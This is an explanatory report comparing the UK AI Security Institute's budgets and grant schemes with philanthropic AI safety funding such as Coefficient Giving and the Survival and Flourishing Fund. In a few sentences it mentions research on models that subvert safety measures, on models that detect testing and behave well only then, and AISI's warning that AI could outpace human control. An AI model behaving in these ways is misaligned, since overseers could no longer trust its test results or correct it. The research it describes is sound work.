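# Government AI safety institute budgets compared with philanthropic AI safety funding

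## Who pays for AI safety work, and what displacement would mean

AI safety work is research, testing and policymaking that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It includes tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, research on how to make AI systems follow their users' intentions, and studies of how governments could check what AI companies do.

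The UK government's 2023 *AI Safety Summit* paper said that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, and proposed defining it as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. Many people in the field mean something narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 independent experts, concentrates on risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, McAleese (2023) used an even narrower definition to add up the field's funding. He included research on the dangers of advanced AI, up to and including human extinction, but excluded work on jobs, fairness, privacy or disinformation. Broader definitions make the government's share of funding look larger, because public research councils have long paid for computer science that is only loosely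 related to safety.

Outside the AI companies, funding for AI safety work comes from governments, foundations and individual donors. Governments fund institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, and the US center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also fund research programmes that make grants to universities and nonprofits. The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Other donors give directly or through intermediaries. One intermediary, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for years mainly distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

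This comparison excludes the safety teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. Their employers pay them, direct them and can close them, so their budgets are little guide to whether states or donors sustain the work done elsewhere. Those budgets are also very hard to estimate. McAleese guessed at the size of each team (5 to 20 people at OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic), roughly doubled typical salaries to cover overheads, and arrived at $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Even a correct figure could mislead, because a researcher who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work, as Farquhar (2017) pointed out in a piece for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Grants that companies make to outside researchers are included as private money.

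### Effective altruism and why the payer matters

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. They compare problems by scale, by how solvable they look and by how neglected they are. For example, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares less than $200 billion a year in overseas aid from all countries with $1.7 trillion of welfare spending in the United States alone, although the world's extreme poor far outnumber poor Americans.

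AI also scored high on this test. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilton guessed at a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Hilton compared the roughly $50 million spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020 with the billions spent on making AI more capable. According to 80,000 Hours, arguments like these had redirected millions of dollars and many careers by 2020. Hilton described AI safety as more or less a subset of effective altruism, since people from the movement had probably started most AI safety organisations. Here, an effective-altruism-linked funder means a donor or grantmaker whose founders, staff or method of choosing causes came from the movement. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving.

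Funders influence what people study. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history based on a table of 323 dated events, links the decline of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, partly to donors who no longer found abstract theory convincing. The table also shows limits to that influence. There were about 37 times as many publications on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one would expect from the roughly $1 million in recorded grants. Companies and universities evidently pay for much research that doesn't appear in grant lists.

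The donor's identity also matters in policy work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that a group working on European policy benefits from having recognisably European funders, and that some conservative groups may not be a good fit for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving also admits there that it was slow to see that technical safety research was becoming more valuable, and a misjudgement by such a large funder can hold back a whole line of work. Governments have different priorities. The AI Security Institute exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, a purpose that favours testing and measurement over work such as advocacy against the government's own policy.

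The other concern is dependence on a few donors. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 donations listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), although the list counts some dollars twice. The list also has more names than independent sources of money, since Moskovitz supplied about $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round. According to the bulletin's launch post, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time.

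Funding decisions also rest with few people. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up funding but concentrates judgement in a few people. A recruitment post for the same organisation, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that most of the philanthropic capital waiting to enter the field depends on a tiny number of advisers.

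### The position before 2023

Two estimates show the size of the field before governments set up their institutes. Farquhar found that in 2014 two organisations did almost all the work. These were the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which together spent $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, and total spending was about $6.6 million, or about $5 million excluding the companies' share.

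McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable venture of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave perhaps $32 million between February and August, then collapsed with FTX in November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, gave about $5 million. All four funders were linked to effective altruism or close to it.

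McAleese compared them with about $1 million a year of academic research on AI safety that did not depend on such donors. That figure is the weak point of the estimate, since McAleese's own range for it ran from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much related research on robustness or transparency is counted. The top of that range would put academic funding, much of it public, close to Open Philanthropy's total. Philanthropy therefore paid for most independent work before 2023 if AI safety is defined narrowly, but the balance is much less clear under a broad definition.

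One early public programme combined government and philanthropic money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy.

### Allocations, outturns and commitments

Public bodies and foundations record money at different stages, so the result of a comparison can depend on which figures are used. An allocation, or in the United States an appropriation, is money that a government or legislature has assigned to a body for a period, whether or not the body spends it. A budget request is only what a government asks its legislature to provide. An outturn is what the body actually spent in a year, as shown in its accounts. According to HM Treasury's *Public spending statistics* guidance, UK departments receive firm spending limits for several years ahead, but the statistics record outturn. SPICe's *Public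 Finance Glossary* (2024), from the Scottish Parliament's research service, cautions that comparisons of spending between years may not be like with like because plans and outturns differ.

A commitment is the full value of a grant when the funder approves it, even if the payments stretch over several years. Candid, a US nonprofit that collects data on about three million grants a year, explains in its *Grants data fact sheet* that if a funder reports commitments, a $5 million grant authorised in 2020 and spread over five years appears as $5 million for 2020. Most entries in Candid's database instead show the amount paid in the year, so even the figures for two foundations in the same database may not be comparable.

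In a hypothetical example, a foundation approves a three-year grant of $30 million. A state institute has a budget of $10 million a year, but it recruits slowly and spends only $7 million in the first year.

| | Foundation's commitments | Foundation's payments | Institute's allocation | Institute's outturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $30m | $10m | $10m | $7m |
| Year 2 | $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
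| Year 3 | $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Total | $30m | $30m | $30m | $27m |

Comparing the foundation's commitments with the state's allocations makes the foundation appear to give three times as much as the state in year 1 and nothing in year 2, though its payments have not changed. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake by comparing a government's three-year funding announcement with a single year of grants.

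Some grants cover several years of work. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. To account for this, Farquhar counted money in the year the work happened. For a set of grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, he assumed no spending that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

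Pledges are less binding than commitments. Clerkin (2025), in *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause*, advises analysts to leave them out of grant totals because they carry no contractual obligation and nobody can reliably tell whether the funder kept them. For example, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch, but only $18.7 million appears in named grants. Clerkin also warns that regranting, where one foundation gives to another that passes the money on, causes the same dollars to be counted twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so adding the two funders' gross figures would overstate what researchers received.

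### What "displaced" can mean

The claim that governments have displaced donors linked to effective altruism could mean that governments now supply most of the money, that they have taken over particular organisations, or that donors withdrew because government funding arrived. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a government could outspend every foundation while each foundation kept giving as much as before.

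Determining whether governments supply most of the money requires yearly totals for both sides that use the same definition of AI safety work, treat multi-year sums alike and count each dollar once. *A genealogy of AI safety* asserts that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but with its figures the result depends on how the money is counted. The eight government programmes on its list total about $339 million. That is more than Open Philanthropy's total, which is $177 million if one adds up individual grants and $304.5 million if one uses its annual totals. But adding SFF's $144 million to the higher figure puts philanthropy ahead by more than $100 million. The government figures also include announcements that cover several years, and because all these sums are cumulative, they cannot show who paid more in any single year.

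If governments took over from donors as funders of particular organisations, those organisations' accounts would show public money making up a growing share of income over several years as donors' grants lapsed. Lists of supporters provide some of this information. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from a safety research nonprofit, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters for 2025, but a list for one year cannot show whether public money is replacing donors' grants.

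The state can also take up a type of work without paying the people who already do it. Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research's early studies of AI control, which look for safety measures that hold even if a model tries to subvert them. AISI now does such research as well, but Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, so AISI's work alone is not displacement. The state would have replaced the donor or the nonprofit only if Coefficient Giving had stopped paying for the work or Redwood had stopped doing it.

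The claim that private giving falls because public spending rises, which economists call crowding out, is about cause and is the hardest of these to establish. Effective altruists have a reason to give less when a government starts funding a problem, since they prioritize problems partly for being neglected. Donors may still consider the problem neglected after the government starts paying. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropy for climate change was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety, and argued for more giving to AI safety.

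The most direct evidence of crowding out would be a donor who turned down an application or cut a renewal and gave public funding as the reason. Researchers could also compare areas that received public money with similar areas that did not, before and after the money came. Changes in total giving are weaker evidence because giving can fall for other reasons. FTX's money vanished in 2022 because the company went bankrupt, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over the kinds of grants it could make, according to Manifund. Giving could also rise despite crowding out, if donors would have given still more had governments stayed out.

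## The UK AI Security Institute's budget since 2023

AISI had a budget of £69 million for the financial year that ended in March 2026. The government then planned to give it £60 million a year until 2030, but in October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million. If all of that arrives before April 2030, AISI's budget will average £90 million a year over four years. These figures are allocations and plans, and there is much less evidence of what AISI has spent, especially in its first two years.

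### The Taskforce and the first two years

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, the institute dates from the run-up to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

The £100 million was a single sum for a new body, so it is hard to compare with the annual budgets that followed. The £66 million that AISI first received for 2025-26 would be a rise if the £100 million were spread evenly over 2023-24 and 2024-25, at £50 million a year, but a cut of about a third if the £100 million were treated as an annual budget.

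Outturn figures would show what AISI actually spent. Until July 2026 AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In a memorandum to Parliament on its 2025-26 budget, DSIT compared its research and development (R&D) plans for that year with its outturn for 2024-25. The memorandum lists AISI's R&D spending in 2024-25 as zero, which DSIT explains by saying that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26".

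AISI was already well over a year old by then. In May 2024 the government had announced up to £8.5 million in research grants under AISI's direction, and in April 2025 DSIT described AISI's new budget as "continued investment". DSIT probably gave AISI a separate line in its R&D figures only in April 2025 and recorded its earlier spending under other headings. These may include the line for other DSIT programmes, which had an outturn of about £624 million in 2024-25. Some of the spending may also lie outside the table, which covers only R&D. A total for public spending on AI safety based on this table would therefore omit whatever AISI spent in 2024-25.

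The announced sums are a poor substitute for the missing figures on actual spending. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits government departments, found that DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25. That total covers everything from research councils to broadband, so AISI may still have spent its full budget.

### The 2025 plan

The figures are firmer from April 2025, when DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for 2025-26. DSIT later raised this to £69.0 million through a Supplementary Estimate, which departments use to revise their budgets late in the financial year. AISI's actual spending may differ from this final budget.

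The longer plan came from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI would receive £240 million. The money came from a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to expand AI use and development in Britain. That settlement also had to cover a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies.

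The yearly plans that DSIT (2025) published that October spread the £240 million over four years, giving AISI £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30. That was a cash cut of about 9% from the original £66 million and 13% from the final budget of £69 million. Over three years, the same sum would have been an increase, to £80 million a year.

In a footnote to the plan, DSIT describes the money as enough to "maintain current operations". AISI could perhaps have done the same work for less if some of its early costs were one-off purchases, but DSIT didn't offer that explanation. In its May 2026 budget request, DSIT (2026) said only that the reduction was in line with the Spending Review settlement.

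Inflation would have deepened the cut each year. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30, the last year of the plan, would buy roughly what £55 million bought in 2025-26. That is about 16% less than AISI's original allocation for 2025-26 and about 20% less than its final budget for that year.

The government was not cutting research in general. DSIT expected its total R&D budget to grow faster than inflation over the same four years. Its plan has nine lines, and only two of them are lower in 2029-30 than in 2025-26:

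| DSIT budget line | 2025-26 | 2029-30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | £8,811m | £9,986m | +13% |
| Contribution to EU programmes | £2,736m | £2,200m | −20% |
| UK Space Agency | £668m | £720m | +8% |
| Met Office | £310m | £347m | +12% |
| National Academies | £217m | £235m | +8% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £184m | £400m | +117% |
| National Measurement System | £130m | £145m | +12% |
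| Office for Life Sciences | £129m | £146m | +13% |
| AISI | £66m | £60m | −9% |

The EU line fell because DSIT's scheme guaranteeing British researchers' EU grants was winding down, and because DSIT assumed an automatic correction to the UK's contribution. AISI's line has no comparable technical explanation. It was the smallest of the nine lines, at about 0.4% of DSIT's planned R&D spending, so ministers could have kept it level with inflation at very little cost. AISI was evidently a lower priority for growth in 2025 than the other research bodies.

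AISI's planned funding extended a year further than most government running costs. This is because DSIT counts R&D as capital spending, and the Spending Review set capital budgets up to 2029-30 but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028-29.

DSIT called these planned figures a guide and kept the right to move money between years and programmes. The Office for Life Sciences' allocation fell from £129 million at the start of 2025-26 to £22.3 million at the end, because DSIT moved much of the money to other departments and to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. AISI's budget changed much less that year, rising by £3 million.

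### The October 2026 increase

The cut was still in place in May 2026, when DSIT asked Parliament for £60 million for AISI and reported that the Treasury had given the department no additional funding since the Spending Review.

Five months later, HM Treasury changed course and announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October ahead of the Budget. The Treasury said the money would support AISI's research, testing of new AI systems and development of technical standards.

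The Treasury gave the £120 million as a single sum with no years attached, although the same announcement promised £10 million "per year" for work on how AI will change jobs. The yearly budget therefore depends on how the government spreads the money. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the £120 million comes on top of the existing £240 million:

| | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Total |
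|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before the increase | £60m | £60m | £60m | £60m | £240m |
| Increase spread over all four years | £90m | £90m | £90m | £90m | £360m |
| Increase spread over the last three years | £60m | £100m | £100m | £100m | £360m |
| Increase spent in 2027-28 and 2028-29 | £60m | £120m | £120m | £60m | £360m |

The average is £90 million a year in all three cases, 30% more than AISI's final budget for 2025-26, so the increase more than reverses the planned cut. The average would be lower if some of the money arrived after March 2030. If the extra funding lasted only a short time, AISI would then have to shrink again or find more money for the staff it had hired.

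"Additional" most naturally means additional to AISI's existing plan. The £120 million could still have come from another government AI programme, in which case AISI's budget would rise but total public spending on AI would not. Only the addition to AISI's plan matters for comparing AISI with a foundation. Judging how much more the state is spending on AI safety would also require knowing which programme, if any, lost the money and whether it had been doing safety work.

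AISI's increase was part of a larger security package. The Treasury also announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Together with AISI's increase, these come to £415 million. Most of the other programmes use AI to defend against threats, so they count as AI safety only under a broad definition. The biosecurity programme includes a new laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. These credits are not part of AISI's budget.

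### What the money buys

DSIT's budget tables show AISI as a single line, with no split between pay, computing, contracts and grants. Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of the pay bill. DSIT's annual report for 2025-26 put AISI's technical staff at over 100 (DSIT, 2026). In October 2026, the minister for AI also referred to more than a hundred technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

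If AISI's technical staff earned £100,000 on average, McAleese's method of doubling salaries to cover overheads would put their cost at £20 million a year for 100 people and £30 million for 150, or about 30% to 45% of the 2025-26 budget. The remaining £39 million to £49 million would have to cover other staff, computing, outside contracts and grants. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed salary, and at £150,000 each, 150 people would cost £45 million.

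Grants account for some of the rest. Besides the £8.5 million scheme of 2024, AISI has run a £5 million Challenge Fund offering up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

AISI may also have access to more computing power than its budget pays for. DSIT put the funding for the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for AI research, in UKRI's budget for 2025-26. Any time AISI used on those machines would probably not count against its own £69 million.

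Much of the money pays for testing. DSIT reported in July 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had reached access agreements with the major developers. It also said that AISI had published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* and that Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, had become an international reference point. DSIT was assessing its own institute, which it called the world's leading government body for research on AI safety and security. The access agreements are an advantage that a budget doesn't capture, because even a well-funded tester can learn little about an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Inspect also benefits people outside government, including nonprofits funded by private donations, because it is free to use.

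Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

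Kyle presented this as a better description of what AISI already did, saying in a statement to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that the team had "always focused on" these priorities. The statement added that AISI's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. DSIT dealt with bias and discrimination through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. The announcement therefore publicly clarified AISI's remit, and Kyle did not claim to be moving staff or money between kinds of work.

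That boundary makes AISI's budget easier to compare with private AI safety funding, because work on fairness is budgeted elsewhere in government. The comparison is still imperfect, because donors who worry about catastrophic risks would count research on biological weapons as AI safety, but many would not count research on fraud. Without a breakdown by topic, nobody outside government can tell how much of the £69 million fits the narrower definition.

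### The move to the Cabinet Office

AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in the summer of 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, announced that the government would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of government, also took responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The reorganisation created an AI Taskforce, separate from the Taskforce of 2023, at the centre of government to drive overall AI strategy. AISI's page on the government's website now places it in the Cabinet Office, although the footer of AISI's own site still named DSIT at the end of November.

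The move will make AISI's spending harder to follow. Its £60 million for 2026-27 was in the budget request that DSIT sent to Parliament in May, before the reorganisation. When government cyber teams moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2025, their budget followed at that year's Supplementary Estimate, and DSIT restated its figures for earlier years. If AISI's transfer is handled the same way, its budget will move in early 2027, along with any part of the £120 million meant for the current year, and its 2026-27 outturn will be in the Cabinet Office's accounts. AISI would then have changed its place in the public accounts twice in two years, and a researcher who looked only at DSIT's figures could mistake the transfer for a closure.

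AISI now reports on risk directly to the prime minister. On 29 November, its directors sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026; AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that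 they will work for more powerful systems.

The government's response could create a good deal of work for AISI, although neither of the passages Burnham read out concerns the institute's own resources. Burnham told the committee that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, and that these experts might work inside the companies. Narayan had already given AISI a significant role in international technical standards as Britain prepared to lead the G20 in 2027. The 2025 plan provided only for AISI's existing operations. If AISI has to supply inspectors as well as help write standards, part of the £120 million will pay for new duties, and its budget for testing and research will grow by less than the headline increase.

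## Grants made by the UK institute and the Alignment Project

AISI has run three schemes that pay researchers outside government. The Systemic Safety Grants came to at most £4 million, and the Challenge Fund offered £5 million. The Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but AISI shares the cost with 15 other backers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders. The backers have not published how much of the £27 million is public money. Even if AISI had paid for everything except OpenAI's known contribution, the three schemes together would cost less than half of its budget for 2025-26. AISI therefore mainly does its own research, although its grants are large for a field as small as alignment research.

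### The Systemic Safety Grants

The government announced up to £8.5 million for these grants in May 2024, but AISI appears to have awarded less than half of that. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects with seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. The government may have kept the rest for later rounds, since Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* referred to an "opening phase". By August 2025, however, AISI was encouraging unsuccessful applicants to try the Alignment Project, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

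Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the competition for AISI and led the evaluation of more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final choice.

The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited proposals from British universities, businesses, civil society organisations and parts of government. Universities lead 17 of the 20 winning projects. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the health technology company Newton's Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

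The grants funded work to protect institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals, courts and telecom networks. At least five of the projects deal mainly with privacy, disinformation or the workplace, subjects that McAleese left out when adding up the field's funding. Others are closer to the work that donors linked to effective altruism fund. For example, a team at Oxford is studying the safety of AI agents that operate computers, and researchers at King's College London are testing how well AI agents cooperate. Only part of the £4 million therefore belongs in a comparison that uses the narrow definition of AI safety.

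### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened the £5 million Challenge Fund to universities and nonprofits worldwide in March 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* describes work on preventing misuse, protecting critical systems from failure and keeping AI agents under human oversight. This work is closer to the main private donors' concerns than most of the Systemic Safety Grants are.

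AISI gave priority to projects that would not go ahead without its support. If it could apply that rule strictly, the fund would displace very little private money, because it would rarely pay for projects that donors were already willing to support. But applicants have a reason to say they have no other funder, and AISI would find this claim hard to check.

The fund ran behind schedule. The UK government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of opening applications, but a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, still listed a closing date of 1 August. The £5 million is the amount offered, and AISI may have awarded less.

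### How the Alignment Project chooses

The Alignment Project funds research on AI control and on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Applicants began with a short expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and of practical use, and whether the team is likely to deliver it. An AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve the plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the final version, because AISI did not want sponsors arguing for proposals they had helped to write.

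More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 winners in February 2026, so about one application in 13 succeeded.

Backers may also score applications by their own criteria and fund different projects. For example, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is funding four projects at Canadian universities, while DSIT funded a team in Germany. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a shared selection process, in which AISI does most of the vetting and other funders use the results.

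Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average would be about £450,000, more than twice the maximum in AISI's other two schemes. The average cash grant would be lower if the total includes computing credits.

The terms suit established institutions. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress, so a small nonprofit needs enough cash to cover its costs until then. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation, although AISI can pair independent researchers with a host. Grants cover salaries, travel, software and some overheads, but not lobbying, staff training or equipment meant to outlast the project. Studies of policy and governance are eligible if they fit the research priorities, but advocacy and most fieldbuilding would need other funding.

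AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general. This may have been so that projects could finish around the end of the government's financial year in March, since AISI had planned to announce decisions in November 2025. AISI did not treat the recommendation as a strict limit. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) reported that DSIT would pay for five of its researchers to work full time for two years.

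Researchers can also receive computing time. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits at the launch, and applicants could ask for dedicated hardware if their work raised security concerns. Companies have a separate route, through which private investors may provide venture capital.

### The research and the winners

When it introduced its research priorities, UK AISI wrote that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". The programme draws on mathematics, economics, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve. If AISI is right about the field, many of these grants fund research that existing donors had neglected, so they add to private funding more than they replace it.

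One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who, with colleagues, will apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They are studying how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and whether letting it remember or forget certain things could make it safer. Another grant went to the Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli. They are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict the kind of model that training will produce.

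LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checking component to act as little as possible on goals of its own.

Some projects could directly help AISI's testing. The ELLIS team is studying whether models can tell when researchers are testing them, since a model that can do this might behave well only during the test. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is developing ways to estimate failure rates so low that ordinary testing would never show a failure.

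Universities lead eight of ten winning projects that the funders or the winners' own institutions have described. LawZero and the ELLIS Institute lead the other two, and companies lead none. Two of the university projects are listed in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's management science and engineering department. The ten are not a random sample, because institutions publicise their own successes and AISI picked its examples to show the programme's range. Still, universities also won most of the Systemic Safety Grants.

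It is less clear how many winners already had philanthropic grants. AISI allows applicants to combine its grants with other funding if they declare it, but did not include those declarations when it announced the winners. Three of the four Canadian project leaders already held research chairs funded by CIFAR, which draws on both public and private money.

The project also has links to nonprofits that donors support. Its seven expert advisers, who guide its research focus, include Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a major grantee of Coefficient Giving. AISI's promise to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of selection matters because Bengio's own nonprofit won a grant.

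### Whose money is in the £27 million

The Alignment Project began with ten named backers, and six more joined by February 2026. The table groups them by type and lists the contributions they have made public.

| Backers | Type | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | UK public bodies | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | Government institute and partly public research organisation | C$1m |
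| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government institute | None |
| OpenAI | AI company | £5.6m |
| AWS | Cloud computing company | Up to £5m in credits |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | AI and technology companies | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropic organisations | None |
| Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures | Investors | None |

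Based on the published figures, public money makes up at most about 79% of the £27 million, since OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about 21%. If the total also includes the full £5 million of AWS credits, the maximum falls to about 61%. The true share could be much lower, depending on how much Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and the others gave.

Canada's contribution is small. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that each of the four Canadian projects will receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, so the rest of the C$1 million would extend only about two of the projects unless CIFAR adds more.

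The fund grew by £12 million between July 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, almost half. OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would affect how many projects AISI could support, but not how AISI chose them. This is credible for the first round because OpenAI announced the grant after experts had reviewed the proposals. The public programme attracted private money rather than crowding it out. However, OpenAI might have given the same amount to other alignment researchers without the programme, so the full £5.6 million may not be new money for the field.

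Company money also creates a possible conflict of interest, because AISI tests leading developers' models. The grants go to outside researchers, which gives AISI some distance from its corporate backers. But if the programme came to depend on those backers, AISI could become reluctant to publish findings that might lead them to withdraw their support.

Coefficient Giving, the effective altruism movement's main source of money, is not among the named backers of AISI's largest grant programme. It may still support some of the same researchers, since AISI allows other funders to contribute to a project.

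Because of this mixture, the full £27 million does not belong in a total for government spending. Adding it to the separate giving of OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences would also count some money twice.

### A laboratory that also makes grants

AISI's budget was £69 million in 2025-26, and DSIT planned £60 million for 2026-27, a total of £129 million. The table shows the estimated share of that total that went on grants. The estimate assumes that AISI paid out the full £9 million of the two smaller schemes in those years, along with its part of the Alignment Project.

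| AISI's part of the Alignment Project | Total grants from AISI | Share of two-year budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £9.0m | 7% |
| Half of the money that did not come from OpenAI | £19.7m | 15% |
| All of the money that did not come from OpenAI | £30.4m | 24% |

The top row is too low for the Alignment Project, since DSIT paid for at least one of its grants. The bottom row is too high, because other backers also contributed and some projects will continue into 2027-28. A share of 10% to 20% therefore seems plausible, but AISI would have to publish its own contribution to confirm this. Even if the whole £30.4 million had been spent in 2025-26, it would have been 44% of that year's budget.

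Most of the money therefore pays for the AI Security Institute's own staff, computing and contracts. The institute describes itself on its website as a research organisation. Even its grantmaking depends on its own researchers, who help to shape the proposals and can advise grant recipients throughout their projects.

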